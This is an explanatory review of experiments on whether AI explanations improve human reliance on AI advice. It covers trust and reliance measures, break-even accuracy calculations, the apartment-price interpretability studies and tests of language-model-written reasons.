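# Do explanations help people use AI advice? Measuring trust, time costs and learning

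## Explanations, trust and reliance: what is measured and how

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model proposes an answer, called the recommendation, and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist reads an X-ray beside a program's list of likely findings, or a loan officer sees a risk score next to an application. Many tools also show why the model gave its recommendation, and the part of the screen that shows this is called the explanation interface.

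Explanations matter because models make mistakes, and people using them need to catch wrong recommendations without rejecting right ones. When this goes well, the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Experiments need to test whether an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad or only makes them accept more of both.

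### Kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation is a factor list, which gives each input a weight for or against the answer. For a loan applicant, missed payments count against and a steady income counts in favour. Two methods, LIME and SHAP, produce many of these lists. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, whose weights form the list. SHAP takes the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs. Each input's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. For text, the list is usually shown as highlighting. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and used LIME to colour the words that had pushed the model towards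 "fake" or "genuine", in three grades of strength.

Heat maps do the same job for images. One method, occlusion sensitivity, covers a patch of the image, records how much the model's output changes, and repeats this across the whole image. The heat map then highlights the patches that changed the output most. Example-based explanations instead show earlier cases with known answers that resemble the present one, and the person judges how well they match.

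Language models can also give written reasons, a paragraph of prose arguing for the recommendation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable and write a short justification from the photographs and specifications. Such a paragraph is easy to read, but it does not necessarily describe the computation behind the answer. Factor lists have a milder form of the same weakness, since LIME's weighted sum only approximates the model. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments, that a right recommendation can come with a wrong explanation, and vice versa.

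Designers of all of these hope that people who see the AI's reasons will know when to disagree. If a review is classified as fake because of the word "the", or the heat map for a lung disease highlights a corner of the film outside the body, the user has grounds to reject the answer. Schemmer and colleagues also consider another possibility, that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Studies have found both outcomes. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that explanations have rarely produced complementary performance, while *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports experiments in which explanations led people to follow wrong advice less often.

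There is also a theoretical reason for caution. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares human participants with an ideal reasoner who uses all the information in the case and the recommendation. An explanation would not change that reasoner's decisions, because it contains only a degraded version of information the reasoner already has. It can still help real people by drawing their attention to something they would have missed or by saving them effort. Whether it does has to be tested empirically, and the answer may well differ from task to task.

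### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from older work on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) begins with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

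Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Experiments on AI advice measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by whether participants follow the recommendation. Trust affects reliance through a person's intention to rely, and other factors can intervene at each step. An operator may trust a controller but not use it because they have no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a customer does not trust the bank's adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available.

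The hotel-review experiment shows that explanations can change behaviour with almost no change in reported trust. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 among participants who saw only the recommendation and 4.40 among those who also saw highlighted words. Yet participants who saw the highlighting were noticeably more likely to switch from a wrong first answer when the advice was right. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed this effect. Even when trust and behaviour are correlated, the correlation can be moderate, such as the 0.425 reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

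A rise in trust is good if people had trusted the system too little and bad if they had already trusted it too much. Lee and See call the match between trust and actual capability "calibration", and they use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A user whose trust hardly varies between cases the model handles well and cases it handles badly has poor resolution, even if their average trust is about right. Resolution is probably more useful than calibration for deciding when to overrule a recommendation.

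Measuring calibration requires comparing each person's ratings with the model's actual performance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the United Kingdom fifteen skin-lesion predictions each, with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. After every case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its quality, and the researchers compared these judgments with the model's performance on the cases that person had seen. The judgments did not get progressively closer to the model's actual performance over the fifteen cases. The researchers also tested different introductions, and only one reliably affected calibration. It disclosed the model's limitations, for instance that a slight blur or rotation of the photograph could change the prediction substantially, and it affected only the case-by-case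 ratings. Participants also had trouble distinguishing trust, trustworthiness and accuracy in their ratings, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single questionnaire item.

### The basic experiment

In the standard test, experimenters randomly assign participants to three groups that decide on comparable cases. One group works without AI, another sees only the AI's recommendation, and the third sees the recommendation plus an explanation. The experimenters know the right answers and have fixed in advance what share of the recommendations is wrong.

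The difference between the no-AI group and the recommendation-only group is the value of the recommendation. The difference between the recommendation-only group and the explanation group is the explanation's use-time value, which is what it adds while it is on the screen. Measuring what people retain for later, unaided decisions requires a separate test. The difference between the no-AI group and the explanation group is the combined value of the recommendation and the explanation, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

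*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows why experiments on explanations need a group that sees only the recommendation. The researchers gave 100 people ten hard visual puzzles each, asking them to infer the missing panel of a pattern. Participants without AI solved 24.6%. Four other groups saw a recommendation, either alone or with written reasons, a heat map, or the model's probability for every answer option. These groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. If the researchers had compared only "no AI" with "AI plus explanation", written reasons and heat maps would each have seemed to double people's accuracy, even though nearly all of the gain came from the recommendation.

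The null result is limited because each group had 20 members, too few to detect a difference of several points, and the groups received recommendations from different models. The same team did find a gain from written reasons when it used law-school admission questions instead of puzzles.

Cohen and colleagues also compared each person's answers before and after seeing the advice and its explanation. Twenty-seven participants answered a puzzle alone, could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation, and could revise it again after seeing the explanation. They were more confident after reading the explanation, but no more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the recommendation and was 48.8% after the explanation. Mean confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the recommendation and 3.81 after the explanation.

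Planting errors makes the AI look worse than it is, but without them participants would see too little bad advice for researchers to estimate how people treat it. If a model is right 95% of the time, a participant with the patience for 16 cases will see fewer than one wrong recommendation on average. Some researchers simulate the advice, as 7 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Others use the model's real outputs but choose which cases to show. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was 86% accurate but chose reviews so that exactly half of its recommendations were wrong. Mishra and colleagues chose three cars that the model judged correctly for every one it judged wrongly, and Cohen and colleagues chose six puzzles that the model got right for every four it got wrong.

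Choosing cases has the advantage that a real model produced the errors and their explanations, but it makes the error rate artificial. Participants in the hotel-review experiment received wrong advice more than three times as often as users of the unfiltered classifier would have.

### AI-first and human-first

Studies differ in whether participants see the AI's advice before or after making up their minds. In an AI-first design, participants see the recommendation from the start and give one answer. In a human-first design, they commit to an initial answer, see the recommendation, and then give a final answer. Most studies use the human-first design. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used human-first and 4 used AI-first, and some of these used both.

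Human-first studies record what the person would have done alone. When someone gives the same answer as the AI, they may have followed its advice or already agreed with it, and only their initial answer can show which. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) object in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real workflows people make no independent decision before seeing the AI's output, and that people may stick to a first answer simply because they gave it.

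Whether people see AI advice before or after making their own judgement can itself change their behaviour. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with an AI tool that marked each finding present or absent and gave a confidence score. Some radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI output together, while the others recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output. Those who made a provisional diagnosis agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. They also found the tool less useful. The extra step did not make them slower, which surprised the researchers.

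In that study, the AI-first group's greater agreement with the AI improved accuracy only marginally, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. The radiologists adopted its wrong findings along with its right ones. This order effect matters for experiments on explanations because human-first participants start out more resistant to advice. An explanation that overcomes their resistance may have a different effect on people who see the advice from the start.

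### Measures of reliance

Overall accuracy is the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 reviewed studies. It doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error, so researchers split it by whether the AI was right. Underreliance is rejecting a correct recommendation, and overreliance is following a wrong one. A helpful explanation reduces at least one of these errors without increasing the other, while an explanation that only persuades people reduces underreliance but increases overreliance.

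In a two-option task, anyone who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one, but with more options a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted a recovery from bad advice only when the participant also found the correct solution. In the puzzle experiment, participants recovered on 16.2% of the wrong-advice trials with written reasons and on 37.5% with probabilities, although the differences among the groups fell just short of significance.

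People can agree with an AI without relying on it, so agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance even when it is calculated separately for right and wrong recommendations. In a two-option task, a participant who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time will agree with 70% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones, which looks like skilled, selective use of advice. With a human-first design, researchers can avoid this problem by looking only at cases where the initial answer and the recommendation differ. With an AI-first design, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) infers acceptance by comparison with a separate no-AI group. For each case, it calculates how much lower the rate of disagreement with the recommendation was among people who saw it, as a proportion of the rate in the no-AI group.

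Schemmer and colleagues turned the human-first version into two ratios, which 9 or 10 of the 22 reviewed studies have since reported. Both use cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice, and these cases can end in four ways.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched to right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
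| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

The switching ratio, which they call relative AI reliance, is the number of switches to right advice divided by all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right. The keeping ratio, or relative self-reliance, is the number of right answers kept divided by all cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always chose correctly between their own answer and the advice would score 1 on each. Both ratios leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice were both wrong, whereas the simple split counts these as overreliance if the person stays with the wrong answer. Leaving them out seems fairer, since the advice did not lead the person away from a right answer.

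Among the 199 participants in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, highlighted words raised the switching ratio from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline result (p = 0.05). The keeping ratio fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change well within chance. So people followed good advice more often, with no measurable increase in following bad advice. Final accuracy stayed low, at 56.3% with highlighting and 53.9% without. People were not significantly more accurate with the AI than they had been without it, and complementary performance did not appear.

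Guo and colleagues think that all such case-by-case scoring mislabels some sensible behaviour. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option cases and the AI is right on 70 of them. If nothing on the screen helps the person tell which 70, the best policy is to follow the AI every time. A person who does so will follow 30 wrong recommendations, and the usual scoring will count all 30 as overreliance.

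Their alternative defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when the two disagree, and compares it with the rate an ideal reasoner would choose. It then divides the shortfall in performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, whatever the overall rate. A plain statement of the AI's accuracy might correct reliance loss, but correcting discrimination loss requires something that varies from case to case, as an explanation is supposed to.

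Studies should also measure decision time alongside these measures, because reading explanations takes effort and a small gain in accuracy may not justify it. Experimental rules can make decision time less informative. For example, Mishra and colleagues made every participant look at each car for at least 20 seconds, which keeps people from clicking through but also hides any time that a quick recommendation might have saved.

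### Break-even accuracy

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping people tell right advice from wrong, as Schoeffer and colleagues prove for two-option tasks. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it on a random 70% of cases, they will be right 58% of the time. If an explanation persuades them to follow it on a random 90% of cases, they will be right 66% of the time. Following the AI more often raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time and the rate of following rises equally for right and wrong advice.

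Usually it does not fall evenly, and then the outcome depends on how often the AI errs. Write *p* for the AI's accuracy, *r* for the share of right advice that people follow and *w* for the share of wrong advice that they follow. In a two-option task:

accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

Consider an invented case. Without explanations people follow 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. With explanations they follow 90% and 80%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accuracy without explanations is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%, and with them 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. The same sum for other levels of AI accuracy gives this:

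| AI accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 76% | +2 points |
| 75% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0 |
| 60% | 68% | 62% | −6 points |

Explanations make participants 10 percentage points more likely to follow right advice and 30 points more likely to follow wrong advice. The gains and losses cancel when 0.10 × *p* = 0.30 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of the advice, which puts the crossing point at *p* = 0.75. In general, the crossing point is the rise in following wrong advice divided by the sum of the two rises. Participants behave identically in every row of the table, but a researcher who planted errors in 20% of cases would report that explanations help, and one who planted them in 40% would report that they harm.

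In this example, explanations improve the result when the AI's accuracy is above 75%, but people would do better still by accepting every recommendation without review. At 80% AI accuracy, accepting everything scores 80%, compared with 76% for people given explanations. When the AI's accuracy is below about 67%, people with explanations do better than the AI alone, but they would do better still without explanations. Improving on the recommendation-only group is therefore different from achieving complementary performance, and a study needs to report both.

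The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues allows the same calculation on real data. The AI's accuracy was fixed at 75%. With written reasons, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, and overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. These figures imply a break-even accuracy of about 33%, lower than a coin toss, so the reasons would seem to help with any AI worth using. But the estimate is imprecise because only a quarter of the trials carried wrong advice, and the pessimistic end of the confidence interval would put break-even at about 64%.

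The same experiment also tested adding separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications. With this addition, people followed right advice 4.9 points more often and overrode wrong advice 6.1 points less often, so its break-even is an AI accuracy of about 55%. The two additions produced similar gains, 2.9 and 2.2 points, at the accuracy the experimenters had chosen, but the gains might differ more with a less accurate AI.

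All of this assumes that people follow the AI's advice at the same rates when its accuracy changes. They may not, since Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on poor ones. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants adjusted to the quality of a model's advice only when they learned the correct answers afterwards. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier question persuaded them as well as one that had always been right. The constant rates in the table are therefore a fair approximation for users who don't learn the correct answers, and an interface that tested well at 80% accuracy could do harm on a batch of harder cases without anyone noticing a change.

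## Apartment prices: seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

An explanation may fail to help people because it does not describe the model accurately. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) ruled out that possibility by using a model simple enough to show on the screen in full, a formula for apartment prices. Participants who saw the formula could check every step of the arithmetic, but they corrected its worst error less than participants who saw only its answers.

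The team, all at Microsoft Research, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They preregistered each experiment by publicly recording their hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it hard to present a chance pattern as a prediction. The version published in 2021 adds some caution about the size of the effects but keeps the main findings.

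### One model, four displays

Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used only bathrooms and floor area. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The other version used all eight facts.

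Some participants saw the two-feature version and others the eight-feature version. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw a black box. A fifth group had no model. The researchers gave both versions the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, and they picked ordinary apartments for which both gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Everyone saw the same facts, and the four groups with a model saw the same predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so those groups differed only in how the model was presented.

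The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. They practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's price, giving their own estimate and then learning the sale price. They then priced twelve new apartments without feedback. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, rated their confidence in it and gave their own estimate of the sale price. This is closer to an AI-first design than a human-first one, because participants who had a model saw its prediction before estimating the price themselves.

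The difference between a participant's guess and the model's prediction shows how well they could anticipate the model, while the difference between that prediction and their own final estimate shows how far they departed from it. Departing from the prediction was usually a mistake on ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than the participants, but it was right when the model had badly mispriced an apartment.

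The last two apartments tested this. Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom home with two bathrooms. The two-feature formula priced it at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $726,000 for floor area, then subtracted $260,000, for a price of $1,516,000. It left out the number of bedrooms, so it couldn't account for how little a third bathroom adds to a one-bedroom apartment, but participants could see the number of bedrooms on the screen. The researchers always showed these two apartments last because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it fail.

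The team predicted that participants would be best at anticipating the outputs of the two-feature model with visible weights. They also predicted that participants would follow this model more closely than the eight-feature black box on ordinary apartments. For correcting the model's mistakes, they registered only a prediction that the groups would differ, although they expected visible weights to help.

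### Better at predicting the model, worse at correcting it

These are the first experiment's averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error against the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
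| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The first prediction held. People who saw two weights were much better at anticipating the model's output than anyone else. But seeing the weights helped only when the model was small, and people who saw eight weights did worst.

The second prediction failed. Participants followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). They reported more confidence in the two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so stated trust and reliance did not match, as in the hotel-review experiment. This small difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

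Having a model improved participants' accuracy by about $90,000, far more than any difference between displays. But they would have done better to copy the model, whose average error on these apartments was below $180,000, based on the individual errors listed in the preprint. None of the displays produced complementary performance.

For apartment 12, participants were shown a predicted price of $1.5 million, and the four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). For apartment 11, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction, but people who saw the weights ended up further from the true sale price. People with no model came closer to that price than people with one, probably because seeing the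 prediction pulled estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring.

The preprint's statistical tables also show that, on the ordinary apartments, participants who saw the weights departed from the model slightly more than those who saw a black box, by $11,000 to $13,000 (p = 0.016). So they departed from it a little more where it was fairly good and less where it was badly wrong, the reverse of what a designer would want. But the difference on ordinary apartments was small, and in the second experiment it could have been due to chance.

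The second experiment addressed the objection that most Americans have no feel for Manhattan prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided prices and fees by ten and recruited 750 new people. This time they predicted in advance that visible weights would make people worse at correcting mistakes, and that the harm would be greater for the stranger apartment. The effect appeared again clearly for apartment 12 (p < 0.001) but fell just short of significance for apartment 11 (p = 0.07). The second experiment's result deserves more weight than the first's because the team had already predicted the direction of the effect.

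If we take these figures at face value, showing people the model's weights would not improve their price estimates, however rarely the model made mistakes. Seeing the weights made estimates less accurate for odd apartments and no more accurate for ordinary ones, so fewer mistakes would only reduce the harm.

### Was it information overload?

The third experiment complicated the story. It used a human-first design, in which 999 people estimated all twelve prices before hearing that there was a model. They then went through the apartments again with the model's prediction beside their first estimate, and could revise. This let the researchers calculate *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

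weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Attributing the black box's predictions to a "human expert" instead of a model also made no significant difference. Unexpectedly, the earlier harm did not recur, and people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes on the two unusual apartments about as well as everyone else (p = 0.34 and 0.85).

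The researchers collected every first estimate in advance because of a problem in a pilot. In the pilot, participants handled one apartment at a time, and those who could see how the two-feature model worked began making first estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. They had apparently learned the weights from earlier apartments and were applying them. This made the pilot unreliable as a measure of advice-taking, but it suggests that a very simple explanation can teach people something they go on to use.

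Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons why the harm appeared in the first two experiments but not in the third. One is information overload, by which they mean that a crowded display draws attention away from something else on the screen, in this case the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. They distinguish this from a strain on working memory, where a person has too much to hold in mind at once. The other reason is that people in the third experiment had already looked at each apartment before any weights appeared, so they had a better chance of noticing the bathrooms.

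Anchoring is the other reason. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate while their own guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People who could see the model's two weights guessed its prediction accurately, and for apartment 12 that prediction was far too high. People with a black box guessed lower, and seeing that lower number may have pulled their final estimate toward the actual price. In the third experiment, the screen showed their own first estimate of the price instead.

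The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, separated the two. The researchers dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction, which removed that anchor, and used only the two-feature model. On odd apartments, a randomly assigned half of the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account. One test case was the old apartment 12, and the other had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

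| Display | Average estimate, 726 square feet | Average estimate, 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Weights visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

The model's displayed prices were $1.5 million and $1.1 million. Without the warning, people who saw the weights were again about $110,000 closer to those prices on each apartment (p < 0.001 for both). The harm therefore doesn't depend on the anchor from the guessing step. With the warning, the difference disappeared on the larger apartment. On the smaller one it roughly halved, and the remaining $50,000 was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

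The effect itself is well supported. In three randomised experiments with separate participants, showing people the model's weights made them less likely to correct a gross overpricing, and a plain warning removed most or all of the difference. Time pressure is unlikely to explain it, since participants had an hour for the whole session and no deadline on any one apartment.

Overload is still a conjecture, because nobody measured what participants noticed. At least one other explanation fits the same results. A person might see the three bathrooms, see that the formula adds $350,000 for each, and conclude that the high price was calculated properly. A warning about the odd layout would make that person mark the price down too. Asking participants afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had, or tracking their eyes, would help show whether they overlooked the bathrooms or were persuaded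 by the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no evidence of this kind about people's thinking.

If overload explains the missed mistakes, eight weights should do more harm than two, but the team saw no strong effect of the number of features on people's ability to correct mistakes. In the fourth experiment, two weights and a constant were enough to produce the full effect. For evidence of overload, the researchers point instead to the ordinary apartments, where people who saw eight weights were worst at anticipating the model, followed it least and made the least accurate estimates. They ran that analysis after seeing the data, and the largest gap in accuracy between displays in the first experiment was only $16,000, about 1% of the average price. Adding up eight products in one's head is also hard for reasons unrelated to attention.

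However the warning worked, it gave people information that the weights did not, because it appeared only on apartments where the model was likely to fail, while the formula was the same for every apartment. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the warning gave people the help they needed with discrimination. But the researchers in the apartment study knew which apartments were odd because they had chosen or built them. A working tool would need a second model to detect unusual cases, as they propose, and that model's false alarms and misses would make the warning less useful. They also suggest asking for the user's own estimate first and hiding the weights until the user asks for them, though they did not test hiding the weights. The third experiment's results are consistent with the idea of asking first, but that experiment also shortened the practice phase and dropped the guessing step, so those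 changes may explain part of the result.

### Clinicians and horse-race handicappers

The idea that extra information can fail to improve judgement is much older than AI advice. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges with varying experience of psychology a real man's case history in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and said how confident they were. Average accuracy rose from about 26% after the first part to 28% after the last, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Guessing would have scored 20%.

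Slovic's 1973 talk to a finance audience, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described a similar experiment with eight expert horse-race handicappers. The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter for intelligence analysts, describes the design more fully. Each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables he would most want from 88 on racing charts, such as the weight a horse would carry or its jockey's record. He then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 anonymised past races, once with each set of variables, and gave his confidence from 0 to 100%.

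On average, the handicappers were as accurate with 5 items as with 40. As they got more information, three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. With 5 items their confidence matched their accuracy, but with more they were overconfident. Slovic also had them judge races a second time, and their rankings changed more between the two attempts when they had more information.

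Results from eight people who split three, two and three cannot establish that extra information is useless in general. The design also made a flat result more likely, because each man had already put his most useful items in the first five. Both experiments added information in steps to a case the judges had already considered, so some of the added confidence may have come from going over the same case again. The CIA chapter warns against taking the findings at face value. It notes that more information sometimes improves analysis and that contradictory information can lower confidence.

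These studies support a different point from the apartment experiments. Oskamp and Slovic gave people more facts about the case, with no AI advice, and the main change was in confidence. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept the facts about the case constant and added facts about the model. Confidence hardly changed, but people became worse at correcting particular errors the model made. The handicappers look more like Cohen and colleagues' puzzle solvers, who became more confident after reading an explanation but no more accurate.

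### Later evidence

The apartment result dates from 2018 and is narrow in scope. The participants were members of the public, the model was a linear formula, and every large mistake involved an apartment with an unusually large number of bathrooms. Specialists might spot odd cases more readily, and a medical model with a systematic bias could mislead people in different ways from a model that misprices a few strange apartments. The team that ran the original study also ran the direct replications. The most similar later studies changed the task and the kind of explanation, so they provide more evidence about the idea of overload than about the original finding.

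Two papers from 2025 examined the burden of explanations. *Engaging with AI* (2025) calculated an "information load" score for six kinds of decision support, including written explanations, visual explanations and questions that the AI asked the user. The questions scored highest, and the paper infers from its results that they probably overloaded people. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested a breast-cancer tool with no explanation and with increasingly detailed ones, and examined mental demand and stress. It concludes that short, relevant explanations can reduce the strain and complex ones can add to it, though it also cites an experiment that found no difference in load between AI with and without explanations. Mental demand is closer to the working-memory strain that the apartment researchers set aside than to the missed detail they had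 in mind.

Evidence from companies suggests that more information can also make people rely on a model less. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared an interpretable and an uninterpretable model at a large fashion company. According to Sara Brown's summary for MIT Sloan, staff were more likely to accept advice from the model they could not interpret. IESE Insight reports that most managers at the clothing retailer Zara departed from a pricing tool's advice more often when they had too many recommendations to check. This finding comes from usage records and concerns the number of recommendations rather than the detail behind each one. Still, it is a reason not to assume that overloaded people will follow a model's advice. People in the apartment experiments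 may have missed reasons to disagree with the model, whereas Zara's managers seem to have fallen back on their own judgement.

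## Logic and exam questions: written reasons that persuade whether right or wrong

In the apartment experiments, the average participant would have done better to copy the model. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same pattern throughout the earlier research on explained advice. In one experiment on deceptive reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's explained advice. The explanations may have helped, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

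### An AI no better than the person

Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's, so that always following the AI would be no better than ignoring it. When the two are equally accurate, the AI alone is right in exactly as many cases as the person alone. To do better, people have to tell these two kinds of case apart, and explanations are supposed to help with that. When the AI is far more accurate, it makes few mistakes for people to catch, and they can do better just by following it.

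The team recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. Others answered 20 four-option logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people without AI help had scored 85% to 87% on the reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The final analysis included about 100 people per group. Participants saw the advice from the start, so Schemmer and colleagues' switching and keeping ratios cannot be calculated from this experiment. They learned the right answer after every case.

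The explanations were highlighted text for the reviews and written arguments of a sentence or two for the LSAT questions. The researchers took the arguments for right answers from a test-preparation book and wrote the arguments for wrong answers themselves, matching the tone and length, so participants had to judge the logic rather than the style. The comparison group saw the recommendation and the model's percentage confidence in it, which is a harder baseline to beat than the recommendation alone.

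On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone (complementary performance). On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, against 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. Accuracy on beer reviews was 88% with highlighting, and the differences on all three tasks were well within chance. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

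Participants could probably already tell from the confidence score where the AI was likely to be wrong. The AI made eight mistakes on each set of reviews, and seven of them were in the half of the cases where its confidence was lower. A participant who doubted the AI when its confidence was low would have been checking the right cases without reading any explanation, and some participants described a cut-off of this kind.

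Book reviews were the exception, where explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy by about 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Unaided people got most of these cases right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI fail on easy cases and learned to discount its advice. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book group said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of the LSAT group.

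### Reasons written by language models

People had to write the LSAT arguments in that study because no program could write them well. Language models now produce such arguments by default, as easily for wrong answers as for right ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested their effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults.

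Each participant answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose replies the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. One question asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right on half the questions. The researchers produced explanations for its wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct. Half the replies included an explanation. Three links to sources appeared in half of the replies with explanations and half of those without. Participants never found out whether an answer was right.

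The first two columns below give the share of answers that participants followed. The last two give the results of the accuracy formula from the first section for an AI that is right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, and for one that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would follow it at the same rates.

| Reply contained | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Accuracy, AI right 50% | Accuracy, AI right 90% |
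|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
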